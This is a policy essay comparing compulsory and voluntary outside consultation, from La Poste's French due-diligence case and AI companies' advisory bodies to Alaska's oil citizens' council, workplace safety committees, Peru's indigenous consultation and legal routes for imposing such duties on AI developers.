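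In July 2020 the union SUD PTT gave formal notice to La Poste, the publicly owned postal group, that its plan fell short, and in December 2021 it sued. The Tribunal judiciaire de Paris, the court of first instance, largely agreed about the risk map in its *Jugement rendu le 05 Décembre 2023*. La Poste had described its risks in very general terms, and it had ranked them after allowing for the precautions it already took, which made nearly all of them look minor. The court ordered the company to produce:

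- a proper risk map
- procedures for assessing subcontractors against that map
- a reporting mechanism, after consulting the unions
- a real system for monitoring whether its precautions worked

La Poste argued that it had consulted the unions about the reporting mechanism. It produced meeting invitations and slides, two of which covered the mechanism at a meeting in 2019, but it had no minutes. The Cour d'appel de Paris upheld all four orders on appeal in its *Arrêt du 17 juin 2025*. It held that the law required the company to share information and exchange views and proposals with the unions before it drew up the mechanism, not merely ask for their opinions on a finished scheme. The company also had to be able to prove that it had done so. La Poste objected that nobody had asked for minutes and no rule required them, but the court held that this made no difference.

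The courts left La Poste a lot of freedom. The appeal court found that the law encourages dialogue on the risk map but doesn't require it. The tribunal refused the union's request for specific measures against harassment, psychological risks at work and undeclared labour among subcontractors, because the law lets a judge require suitable measures but not choose them. La Poste had to work out with its stakeholders, for example, whether to end a subcontractor's contract at the first offence or start with penalties. The tribunal also let the company keep its list of suppliers private. It rejected the union's request for a penalty of €50,000 per day of delay, because La Poste had been improving its plan every year.

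La Poste (2025) welcomed the appeal ruling as a substantial correction of the tribunal's reading of the law. That view has some merit, because the tribunal had defined consultation as a willingness to devise a measure jointly, while the appeal court required only an exchange of views and proposals. But La Poste had failed to prove that even such an exchange took place.

A similar law for AI could let a court order a developer to discuss its release policy with hospitals before writing it, and to keep a record of the discussion. The court wouldn't decide whether a model was safe to release. The French procedure would be far too slow to review individual releases. The tribunal's orders took effect without waiting for the appeal, but they came nearly three and a half years after the union's first notice. In that time, a developer that released a model every 60 days would have released about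 20 models.

La Poste has since talked to its unions more. According to its *Plan de vigilance 2025* (2026), it met them separately before drawing up its latest risk map, and their views affected how it rated dangers such as exposure to hazardous materials. The courts hadn't required those talks, but they had required consultation on the reporting mechanism, and La Poste held a meeting about it with all the representative unions in September 2025. The plan describes this meeting in one place as a consultation and in another as a meeting to present the existing arrangements and their results. The second description sounds similar to what the appeal court had found inadequate.

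## What outside advice has changed inside AI companies

Unlike La Poste's unions, the outsiders who advise AI companies have no right to sue when a company fails to consult them. The companies invited them, chose the subject and could nearly always ignore their advice. The main exception is Meta's Oversight Board, whose rulings on individual posts bind the company.

### Asking the public how a model should behave

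Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a "constitution", a written list of principles that the model uses during training to choose between possible answers. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked members of the public to write an alternative. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the process.

A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region. It couldn't match them by race, and the researchers left out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI. The participants proposed rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals. The researchers then cut 1,127 proposals to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense and rules they thought the training method couldn't implement, such as "The AI should report illegal activity".

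To choose among the rest, the researchers used software that sorted the voters into two groups with similar opinions. They scored each proposal by multiplying the two groups' levels of support:

score = share of group A that agreed × share of group B that agreed

Only proposals that scored at least 0.723 went into the public constitution, so each needed the support of at least 72% of each of the two groups. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) warns that the process is a kind of majority rule. The scoring is stricter than majority rule, since a proposal backed by all of one group and half of the other would score only 0.5. But it protects only groups large enough for the software to find. In the sample of 1,002, ten people with an unusual problem would still have needed at least 72% of each group to support their proposal.

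About half the ideas in the public constitution were already in Anthropic's. The public version put more weight on impartiality and on making answers accessible to disabled people. The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, so any difference in behaviour should have come from the principles.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
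| General knowledge | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Social bias | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |
| Helpfulness, relative to an existing Claude model | 6 points | 8 points |
| Harmlessness, relative to an existing Claude model | 0 points | 22 points |

The last two rows come from people who chatted with two models at once and picked the better answer. A lead of 22 points means winning about 53% of such comparisons, and it was only just statistically significant. The paper's table labels that row "harmfulness", which would make the public model the safer one, but the text describes it as harmlessness. Either way, using the public's rules reduced performance very little. Huang and colleagues did not directly measure whether either model followed its constitution.

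Because this was an experiment, Anthropic was free to use or ignore the result. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle from the exercise on respecting disability rights. This was a real change to a product, but a small one given the list of 95 ideas.

OpenAI's Model Spec, its equivalent of a constitution, sets out how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 English readers across 19 countries, a third of them living in the United States. Without reading the Spec, each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts OpenAI had chosen on sensitive subjects. An OpenAI model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably affected how it interpreted the Spec,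 so the figure may overstate how well the Spec matches people's views.

The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI's researchers used them to propose changes, and an internal review decided which to adopt. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the announcement, describes one adopted change. The Spec would now state that ChatGPT may write political content for a broad audience about any politician or party, provided the content doesn't manipulate people by exploiting their characteristics.

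OpenAI did not adopt two other popular requests, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). Many participants wanted ChatGPT to write more political content tailored to particular audiences, which OpenAI refused because someone could use it to target individuals on a large scale. Many also wanted it to write erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI put off pending more research.

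Both decisions are defensible. Participants had ranked answers one prompt at a time, and OpenAI notes that someone judging a piece of erotica this way wouldn't be thinking about children's safety. But OpenAI chose that method, which didn't show participants such trade-offs, and it didn't take its final proposals back to them. It also says it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy, so the public had the least influence over the most important rules.

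A successor project, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026), used the same initial study but focused on the reasons people gave. Participants had rated and written criteria for a good answer to each prompt, and OpenAI published about 15,000 of these criteria, covering 986 prompts. Some of them conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was that the model should avoid religious commentary unless the user wanted it, while another was that it should include relevant Islamic context.

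The researchers tested whether the criteria could predict which answers people would prefer. They asked 982 people, 297 of them new to the project, to rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. People preferred the answer that scored better on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. OpenAI offers the data for studying disagreements and comparing models, and stresses that the criteria represent the participants' views, not its own. It also published a shorter list of the most popular compatible criteria, which it says often reflects the participants' dominant views. An outsider could use the full data to check whether a model's answers disregard a minority's views, but OpenAI hasn't promised to act on the results.

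### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta set up the Oversight Board in 2020 to review its decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. Meta chose the first co-chairs, who then worked with the company to choose the other founding members. The members included academics, journalists and people from civil society. The Board can require Meta to restore or remove a particular post, but its policy recommendations aren't binding, as Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* explains.

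Meta publicly answers every recommendation from the Oversight Board, which makes the Board the best available example of a duty to respond, although a voluntary one. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 317 recommendations since 2021, of which 74% were implemented, in progress or, by Meta's account, things it already did. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) reports that the company had answered 326 recommendations by the end of 2025 and had committed to carrying out 80% of them or exploring whether it could. Both percentages can overstate how much the advice changed, because the 74% includes practices that predated the advice and the 80% would include proposals that Meta explored and then dropped.

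Meta gives a more useful breakdown in an appendix on the second half of 2025, which lists 21 recommendations as complete, 49 as in progress, 17 as long-term work and 2 as closed to further updates. The list presumably omits recommendations completed in earlier years, so 21 out of 89 isn't the overall success rate. But the breakdown suggests that much of the 80% is unfinished work.

Some of the completed changes are easy to verify. After advice from the Oversight Board, Meta gave users more specific notices when it removed their posts at a government's request. *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) reports that over a year the rate at which users received notices rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram.

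The Board had much less influence over Meta's largest recent change of policy. In January 2025 Meta dropped some of its restrictions on insulting gay people and women, and said it would stop scanning for less serious violations. In April, three months after the announcement, the Board rebuked Meta and made 17 recommendations, according to The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). Meta later chose to consult the Board before deciding on the extension of Community Notes, which let users add context to posts, beyond the United States.

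Meta also pays for the Board. Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026) reports that the company had earlier promised at least $30 million a year for three years and has now extended its funding. Money committed years in advance gives the members some protection if they annoy the company, though they still depend on Meta for the next extension.

### OpenAI's well-being council

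OpenAI announced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI in October 2025 with eight members. OpenAI chose them, starting with psychologists and other researchers it had already consulted informally and then looking more widely. By June 2026 the company's page listed six members. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) makes clear that the council only advises: "We remain responsible for the decisions we make".

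The advice OpenAI has described is mostly about how to build features it had already decided on. Before the council formally existed, some of its members helped the company decide which parental controls to introduce first and how to tell parents that a teenager seemed to be in distress. OpenAI credits them with making those messages more caring. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026), OpenAI added that it was working with the council on a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact.

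ChatGPT's "adult mode" was a harder test of outside advice. At about the time OpenAI announced its wellness council, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT would begin to allow erotica (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI establishes eight-member wellness council to guide healthy AI interactions*). The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* reports that Altman hadn't told his staff beforehand, so he probably hadn't asked the council either.

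All eight members opposed OpenAI's plan for an adult mode in ChatGPT, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that children would find a way to access adult mode. OpenAI continued with the plan. At one point its age-checking system mistook about 12% of minors for adults, which would be 12 million people based on The Decoder's figure of 100 million underage users a week. By March 2026 OpenAI had postponed the launch indefinitely, but said adult mode was still coming.

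The council may have contributed to the delay, but OpenAI couldn't tell children from adults, which gave it an obvious reason to wait even without the council's advice. Many of the people OpenAI surveyed in 2025 also wanted erotica, while the specialists it consulted didn't. A company in that position can follow either group and truthfully say that it consulted outsiders.

### Axon's ethics board

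Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an AI ethics board whose members included law professors and a digital-rights litigator. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, provided the board's staff, and the centre's director, Barry Friedman, chaired the board. The members knew that Axon could refuse their advice.

For some years Axon often took the advice of its AI ethics board. Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) credits the board with persuading the company to withdraw a tool that collected data from social media and to leave facial recognition out of its products. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, accepted the advice on facial recognition in 2019, citing both ethical concerns and the technology's limitations, according to Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams* (2025). Six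 years later, in December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that compare faces with a list of 6,341 people. Smith calls the trial early field research, not a product launch, according to Ada Derana's *AI-powered police body cameras get tested in Canada*.

The board broke up over a drone armed with a Taser. Axon told the members about the idea in 2021, and they spent months working out conditions for a small trial in which police might use the drone instead of a gun. They wanted Axon to rule out autonomous weapons and to sell only to police forces whose legislatures had authorised the drone. In May 2022 they voted 8–4 against the trial, even with safeguards. The Policing Project's *ION Takeaways* gives their reasons, including the existing misuse of Tasers and the chance that police would use force more often.

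Later that month a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones to be stationed in schools and other public places and linked to surveillance cameras. The board had never assessed that use. Friedman said in The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) that he had begged Smith to consult the board before announcing the plan, as its operating principles required.

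Nine of the board's twelve members resigned on 6 June. Axon paused the project and said that it had only meant to start a conversation, according to Police Magazine's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022). The digital-rights group EFF (2022), one of whose lawyers had sat on the board, attributed the pause to public protest as well as the resignations. Axon was promoting armed drones again by January 2023 and later bought a maker of military drones.

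Axon had therefore broken its promise to consult, and the board members' only remedy was to leave. This is the one case here in which a legal duty to consult would clearly have changed what the company had to do. Such a duty might not have changed the outcome, since Axon already knew that most of the board opposed a far more cautious plan.

### Does advice fail when it would delay a product?

Voluntary advice seems to work on wording and other easy changes. The evidence that it fails when it would delay a product is weaker.

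| Advice | What it would have meant | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| Make OpenAI's alerts to parents more caring | New wording | Followed it |
| Give Meta's users more specific notices | A small change to the product | Followed it |
| Let ChatGPT write more tailored political content | Looser rules | Refused |
| Withdraw Axon's social media tool | Losing a product | Followed it |
| Keep facial recognition off Axon's cameras | Delaying a product | Followed it for six years |
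| Don't test Axon's Taser drone | Delaying a product | Announced a bigger plan, then paused |
| Don't launch ChatGPT's adult mode | Delaying a product | Carried on, then postponed |

Companies usually followed advice that was easy to carry out. The exception was the advice to allow political content, which OpenAI could have followed by rewriting a few sentences but rejected because of what people might do with that content. It is less clear how much the advice mattered, since some of these changes might have happened without it. A company that asks child psychologists how to word an alert has probably already decided to word it kindly.

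Advice against a product sometimes succeeded. Axon withdrew one product and held another back for years. In both cases where the company went ahead anyway, it later stopped, at least for a time. In three of the four product cases, the company had another reason to wait. Facial recognition didn't work well enough in 2019, OpenAI's age checks let children through, and Axon faced a public outcry. Outside advice may delay a product mainly when the company already has another reason to wait, but that is a guess based on very few cases.

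The cases are also a poor sample. Companies published most of the successes themselves, while the public learned of OpenAI's dispute over adult mode from reporters and of Axon's broken promise because nine people resigned. The record lacks advice that companies quietly ignored and advice that stopped products before the public heard of them, so outside advice could be more or less effective than these cases suggest.

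None of these cases appears to have concerned a decision to train or release a frontier model. The Americans who wrote Anthropic's public constitution influenced how one experimental model behaved, but nobody asked them whether to build it. Adult mode comes closest, because the council gave a view on whether OpenAI should release it, but it was only a feature of a chatbot already in use. Holding back a whole model would cost far more than holding back a feature. A month's delay would cost the hypothetical developer about $200 million, and no company has yet shown that it would accept such a loss on outside advice.

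## What compulsory consultation did in other industries

Axon could announce its Taser drone without consulting its ethics board because only its own promise required it to. Oil companies in Alaska, employers in Oregon and the government of Peru were required by law to consult. Most research on such laws examines whether consultation changed decisions. Much less examines whether anyone was safer afterwards, and the best-known finding on safety has not held up well.

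### The citizens' council at Valdez

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. Its part on oil terminals, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 33—Navigation and Navigable Waters*, records that many people blamed complacency among the companies and the officials who monitored them. To remedy this, Congress involved local citizens, as the Sullom Voe terminal in the Shetland Islands already did.

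The resulting body is the Prince William Sound Regional Citizens' Advisory Council (PWSRCAC). According to PWSRCAC's *2025 Recertification Evaluation* (2025), it has 19 member organisations, including towns affected by the spill, Alaska Native groups, fishing and environmental bodies, and the state chamber of commerce. Each chooses its own representative. Government agencies have seats without votes, and the oil companies have no seats.

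The council can only advise, and the Act bars the bodies it creates from suing anyone, except over contracts. By default, the council makes recommendations to an association of industry and government representatives. If the association rejects a recommendation or changes it significantly, it must give written reasons within five days. The companies can instead contract with an existing citizens' group to serve as the council. This satisfies the default terms as long as the companies keep paying and the government certifies each year that the group represents the area.

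The Prince William Sound council is the second kind. It signed its contract with Alyeska, the company that runs the pipeline and the terminal, in February 1990, six months before the Act became law. Many of its founders campaigned for the Act's provisions on citizens, according to PWSRCAC's *Oil Pollution Act 1990*. The five-day duty to respond is part of the default terms, so this council can insist on an answer only if its contract entitles it to one.

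The Act protects the council's income better than its right to an answer. If Alyeska stopped paying, the default terms would apply again, and under those terms the government's approval of the companies' oil spill plans lasts only while the companies fund a council. Alyeska paid PWSRCAC $2 million a year at first and about $4.27 million in its 2025 financial year. American prices have more than doubled since 1990, so the payment has probably fallen slightly in real terms. It is a small sum for a large industry, and equals about one seven-thousandth of the invented developer's compute bill.

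PWSRCAC's *Contract between the Council and Alyeska* describes the council as absolutely independent of Alyeska. But the two sides renegotiate the funding every three years, and Alyeska can audit the council. A settlement that followed a 2010 audit also requires the council's managers to check every year that the council is complying with the contract (PWSRCAC, 2024).

The contract gives the council access to Alyeska's facilities. The company also sends the council's staff two reports every morning, one on tanker schedules and one on which spill response vessels are available. But the council doesn't get everything it asks for. After a fire near one of the terminal's large oil tanks in August 2023, it asked Alyeska and the state fire marshal for the investigation report, and it was still waiting in November 2025.

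### What the council changed

The council's clearest recent success began with complaints from current and former Alyeska employees. The council hired the lawyer Billie Garde to investigate, and in 2023 she reported unacceptable safety risks at the terminal. Alyeska then brought in an outside auditor, added training and reviewed its overdue maintenance. It also drew up an action plan and reported regularly on its progress, according to PWSRCAC's *Addressing Risks and Safety Culture at the VMT*. Employees of an AI developer could take complaints to a similar body that had its own funding and didn't need the company's goodwill.

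Other advice has taken much longer to have an effect. The liners around 14 storage tanks are meant to keep spilled oil out of the groundwater, but inspections between 2014 and 2017 found cracks and holes in them. In 2019 the council urged the state's environmental regulator to make sure the liners would work. The council then paid for research into how to test them without digging them up. In February 2025 the regulator gave Alyeska until November 2028 to finish its inspections, and in August Alyeska switched to a different test. If Alyeska meets the deadline, the inspections will end nine years after the council's recommendation.

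The council also lobbied the government to replace a Coast Guard vessel at Valdez and repair weather buoys that help officials decide when loaded tankers may leave. Both happened in 2025. One of Alaska's senators had also wanted the vessel replaced, and the state legislature had passed a resolution about the buoys.

These examples come from the council's application for recertification, so the council had good reason to choose flattering ones. To its credit, the council also reports that Alyeska disputes its study of fumes released when snow damaged the tanks' vents, though it says Alyeska hasn't explained what is wrong with the study.

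Independent accounts are less favorable, though much older. GAO's *Oil Spill Prevention* (1993), an evaluation by Congress's auditors, found that Alaska's two citizens' councils had greatly increased public involvement. They had also advised extensively on spill plans, tanker escorts and terminal operations, according to Maritime Reporter (1993). But mistrust persisted, and the partnership Congress wanted had not yet developed. Busenberg (2000), in *Resources, political support, and citizen participation in environment policy*, studied a council that oversees Alaska's marine oil trade, almost certainly this one. It had more resources than any other council in the published research but uneven success in getting its proposals adopted, so money, though it may be necessary for good advice, evidently doesn't ensure that a company follows it.

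No study appears to have measured whether the council made spills less likely. The Sound has had no comparable spill since 1989, but the same Act also ordered a navigation light near the reef the tanker hit, better tracking of tankers, and local stocks of clean-up equipment with exercises twice a year. The pipeline now carries about a quarter as much oil as in 1988, so fewer loaded tankers leave Valdez. Congress hoped to set up similar programmes at other major terminals, which would have allowed a comparison, but Alaska's two councils appear to be the only ones.

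A standing council would probably suit AI better than a new consultation for every model. Its staff could follow a developer from month to month, as the Alaskan staff follow Alyeska, and notice changes. Choosing the members would be harder than in Alaska, where most of the people at risk from a spill live around the same stretch of water. California would also need a substitute for the Alaskan funding rule, because the state doesn't approve developers' safety frameworks and so has no approval to withdraw.

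### British safety committees

Workplace safety committees, in which managers and employees discuss hazards, are common enough for researchers to compare injury rates. *Unions, Safety Committees and Workplace Injuries* (Reilly et al., 1995) used a 1990 survey of British workplaces to compare injury rates at 432 private manufacturing establishments, grouped by how they handled safety. The comparison allowed for size, industry, region and the make-up of the workforce.

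Reilly et al. estimated 10.6 injuries per 1,000 employees where managers handled safety without consulting anyone, and 5.7 fewer where unions chose all the employee members of a safety committee. British safety officials repeatedly cited the study as evidence that committees with union representatives halved injuries, and the TUC, Britain's federation of trade unions, has made the same claim.

A later reanalysis did not support the result. In *The Relation between Arrangements for Health and Safety and Injury Rates*, Nichols, Walters and Tasiran (2004) rebuilt the analysis as closely as the published details allowed, then simplified it and repeated it with data from a 1998 survey.

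| Analysis | Injuries per 1,000, managers alone | Injuries per 1,000, with consultation |
|---|---|---|
| Reilly et al., 1990 survey, union-chosen committee | 10.6 | 4.9 |
| Nichols and colleagues, same comparison | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| Same survey, any form of consultation | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| 1998 survey, any form of consultation | 16.3 | 15.6 |
| 1998 survey, adjusted for which workplaces consult | 36 | 26 |

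The 1998 survey counted more kinds of injury, so the rates can be compared only within each row. In the second row, the reduction falls from more than half to about 12%, which is not statistically significant. The reduction in the third row is just short of significance, and the one in the fourth is far from significant.

Nichols and colleagues blame the survey's small size. The original analysis used 42 variables for 432 workplaces, and two of its eight categories of safety arrangement contained only 13 workplaces each, so classifying a few factories slightly differently could change the result. Even in the original results, committees with no union-chosen members did almost as well as those with only union-chosen members, a finding that the officials and unions who cited the study generally left out.

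### Why workplaces with committees differ

A second problem is that committees are not spread randomly across workplaces, and a bigger survey would not have solved this. When the 1990 survey took place, only workplaces with recognised unions had a legal right to demand a committee. Litwin (2000), in *Trade unions and industrial injury in Great Britain*, found that unions tend to organise in accident-prone workplaces and then reduce injuries there, although Nichols and colleagues have doubts about the statistics.

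Suppose a committee cuts injuries by a quarter, and employees demand committees mainly in factories that would otherwise have 40 injuries per 1,000 workers. Those factories end up with 30. If safer factories without committees also have 30, comparing the two groups would make committees look ineffective. The bias can also go the other way. A careful manager may set up a committee, buy better machine guards and train new staff properly, and the committee would then get credit for injuries that the guards and training prevented.

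Committees may also encourage workers to report injuries they would once have kept quiet about. Fenn and Ashby, whose work Nichols and colleagues review, found more reported injuries and illnesses in workplaces with these arrangements. Better reporting or more dangerous work seems a more likely explanation than harm caused by the committees. If a consultation duty led AI developers to report more incidents, the increase would not prove that the duty had failed.

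The last row of the table shows a statistically significant reduction of 28% after an attempt to correct for how workplaces come to have committees. For this correction, Nichols and colleagues used average pay to help predict which workplaces consult their employees. The method works only if pay is otherwise unrelated to injuries, but dangerous jobs sometimes pay more because they are dangerous. Nichols and colleagues cautiously conclude that managers shouldn't handle safety alone, and that the data can't show which form of consultation works best.

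Annalee Yassi and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion in a 2013 review of the wider research on joint committees, finding that committees depend on training, access to information, support from senior managers and a clear mandate with real powers. A law can supply all of these except the support of senior managers.

### Oregon's compulsory committees

Oregon made safety committees compulsory for most employers in 1991. This gives researchers a fairer test than the British surveys, because careless firms had to set up committees along with careful ones. The Oregon Revised Statutes' *Rules for ORS 654.176; contents* (2015) requires a committee to have equal numbers of employer and employee representatives, and the employees must be volunteers or elected by their colleagues. Employers have to pay them for their time and keep written records for inspectors. The version for farms, in Oregon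 OSHA's *Safety Committees and Safety Meetings*, also makes employers respond to a committee's recommendations within a reasonable time, but it doesn't mention giving reasons.

Government inspection records for the two years before and after the change show that the law made enforcement of safety rules considerably stronger in unionised workplaces but only slightly stronger in non-union ones, although the legal duty was the same.

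A union can train committee members, tell them which rules their employer is breaking and protect them if they call an inspector. An elected employee without a union has the same role but much less help. Compliance also varied between firms, and some committees did far more than others even among unionised workplaces.

The comparison measured enforcement. Tougher inspections may also prevent accidents, but it didn't test that. The results suggest that a consultation duty for AI developers would achieve more if the people consulted belonged to an organisation with its own staff and could take a complaint to a regulator. If the law only gave seats to individual members of the public, they might end up in the same position as Oregon's non-union employees.

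### Worker seats on German company boards

German law goes further than consultation by requiring many companies to let workers elect a third of the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. Shareholders elect the rest, and their representatives can outvote the workers' representatives.

A change in the law in August 1994 made it possible to measure the effects of those seats. It exempted newly founded stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees, while similar companies founded slightly earlier had to keep their worker seats. In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared companies founded before and after the change. Because the founding date decided which rule applied, the comparison largely avoids the problem that companies that choose to listen to workers may differ from the rest.

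Companies with workers on their boards invested more in buildings and equipment, outsourced less of their work, and employed a somewhat more skilled workforce. Worker seats had no clear effect on profits, and workers didn't take a larger share of profits in wages. These results count against the fear that sharing control with workers discourages investment. They also suggest that minority seats can affect decisions even when the minority loses every vote, perhaps because directors have to explain their plans to people who know the business.

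However, those directors represented people with a stake in the company's growth, and the study tested economic outcomes, not safety. If worker directors had the same effect at a frontier developer, the company might invest more in chips. Directors chosen by hospitals or water companies would have different interests, and the German evidence doesn't show how they would behave or whether other directors would speak as freely in front of them.

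### Consulting indigenous peoples in Peru

Peru's consultation law covers projects that are more like the release of a frontier model, because they can permanently change the lives of people who gain little from them. In 1994 Peru ratified an international convention that requires governments to consult indigenous peoples on measures that directly affect them. It didn't pass a law to implement the convention until 2011, two years after 33 people died in clashes at Bagua over decrees that opened up land in the Amazon.

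The government, not the mining or oil company, has the duty to consult. Any agreement it reaches is binding. If there is no agreement, the government decides, so the people consulted have no veto.

The timing has weakened the duty further. For mines, the government has generally consulted communities after approving the environmental study and just before authorising work to begin. By then the company has settled the design and usually has the use of the land. For oil and gas, the consultation comes before the government approves a contract, when nobody knows exactly where the wells will go. An AI law that required consultation only before training or only before release would have the same problem of consulting too early or too late.

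In *Unfulfilled Promises of the Consultation Approach* (2016), Riccarda Flemmer and Almut Schilling-Vacaflor found that indigenous groups had little effective influence in consultations over extractive projects in Peru and Bolivia, partly because the state and the companies had far more power. Communities could sometimes negotiate benefits or conditions, but consultation doesn't appear to have led the Peruvian government to refuse a mine. There seems to be no reliable count of how many projects consultation changed.

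Protest has done more than consultation to stop projects. Newmont suspended its Conga gold mine in northern Peru in 2011 after large demonstrations, and has not built it. Consultation can still be useful, because a community may prefer a better road and a cleaner river to a long fight. But a government that wants a mine's taxes is a poor judge of whether the mine should go ahead, and a government competing for AI investment could have the same conflict of interest.

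### What hundreds of cases show

Each of these examples might be unusual, so a larger collection is useful. Thomas Beierle and Jerry Cayford collected 239 American cases of public involvement in environmental decisions for *Democracy in Practice* (2002). They scored each case on whether participation brought public values into the decision, improved its quality, reduced conflict, built trust and informed people.

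Most of the cases did fairly well. The quality of the process mattered more than the difficulty of the dispute, and participation worked better when the agency in charge was responsive and the participants were motivated. Intensive methods, such as negotiation among a small group, generally scored higher than public hearings. Some of the small groups may have agreed more easily because they left out awkward people or subjects.

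The scores came from case studies that other people had written. Researchers may write about a lively negotiation more readily than a poorly attended hearing, so the collection could make participation look better than it usually is. There was also generally no matching decision made without public involvement to compare against, and a responsive agency might have made a good decision anyway.

The US National Research Council reviewed this evidence and much more in 2008. Its panel concluded that participation done well improves the quality and legitimacy of decisions and can lead to better environmental results. It also warned that participation done badly can do more harm than good. These findings are little help to a legislature trying to predict the effects of compulsory consultation, since companies that consult only because they must are the most likely to do it badly.

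Most of these cases also involved public agencies, which have a duty to serve the public. A frontier developer faces pressure from investors and release dates, so the case of the Alaskan council is probably a better guide to how a developer would respond to compulsory consultation.

### Paying for expertise

Taking part costs money even when the law guarantees a hearing. For decades, California has let groups that represent customers in utility cases before its Public Utilities Commission claim the cost of their lawyers and experts, if taking part would otherwise cause them significant financial hardship. The utility pays and recovers the money through customers' bills.

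The group must also have made a "substantial contribution" to the commission's decision, which usually means the commission adopted at least part of one of the group's arguments or recommendations. Each award is therefore some evidence that outside expertise influenced a decision, but the commission is judging what influenced it, and it might have reached the same view with only its own staff. Awards don't show whether customers got safer gas pipes or lower bills.

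Paying only for successful arguments discourages groups from wasting time, but also steers them towards arguments the commission is likely to accept. An expert who correctly warns of a danger but persuades nobody may get nothing. Groups must also cover their costs until the case ends. In 2013 the state auditor found that the commission often missed its legal deadline for deciding claims, a delay that is hardest on small organisations.

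An AI law could copy the funding without that condition. A regulator could approve a budget before each consultation, pay part of it in advance, and pay the rest for competent work whether or not the developer followed the advice. If four developers held a total of 24 consultations a year, and five groups each spent $100,000 on experts for each consultation, the total would be $12 million a year, which the developers could easily afford.

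## Whether the law can hold a developer to these duties

Congress, the European Union and American states could each try to impose a spending floor or a consultation duty. Congress has the strongest power, because it can regulate any company that sells AI across state lines and no state can override it. But it would probably have to write the percentage into the law rather than leave it to an agency. The FRONTIER Act would give a Commerce Department official narrow power to make rules, including minimum requirements for safety frameworks, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A rule that every framework must commit 25% of compute to safety would stretch that power. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, warns that courts have lately been sceptical of agencies that read broad authority into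 general wording.

A federal spending floor also looks unlikely soon. Democrats won both houses in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But President Trump opposes binding rules on AI, and overriding his veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even a united Democratic party would need up to 31 and 11 more votes, respectively. The podcaster Rob Wiblin, who wants much stricter AI rules, suggests funding the federal AI centre through bills that a president can't easily veto, such as the annual defence bill. A spending floor would be much harder to add to such a bill.

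The EU could amend its AI Act, which already covers companies that sell models in Europe, wherever they train them. A developer could argue in the EU's courts that a spending floor was disproportionate, but it could not rely on the American constitution. The Commission would have to propose the change, and Parliament and the member states would have to agree to it, which usually takes years.

A state can move faster than the federal government, and California already has Becker's bill. But a state law is open to more legal objections than a federal one, and no court appears to have ruled on a duty like either of these for AI developers.

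### What Congress could override

A valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, which lawyers call preemption. Congress has so far passed nothing that would preempt a state spending floor, but the Trump administration has tried to restrain the states anyway. In December 2025 an executive order set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal regulation already overrides some of them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports EPIC's opposing view that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to preempt state law. EPIC seems right about the order, since telling lawyers to sue a state doesn't change the law. But a lawsuit can lead a state to weaken its law before a court rules. Colorado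 replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, while cases brought against it by the Justice Department and xAI were still undecided.

Four federal texts show what Congress might do.

| Text | State laws it would override | Likely effect on a state spending floor |
|---|---|---|
| Obernolte and Trahan's draft, June 2026 | For three years, laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models | Overrides it |
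| FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July | New duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting | Leaves the percentage but overrides the reports and audits |
| Anthropic's draft, October | Rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting | The same |
| Trahan's outline, 19 November | Only laws less protective than the federal one | Leaves it in place |

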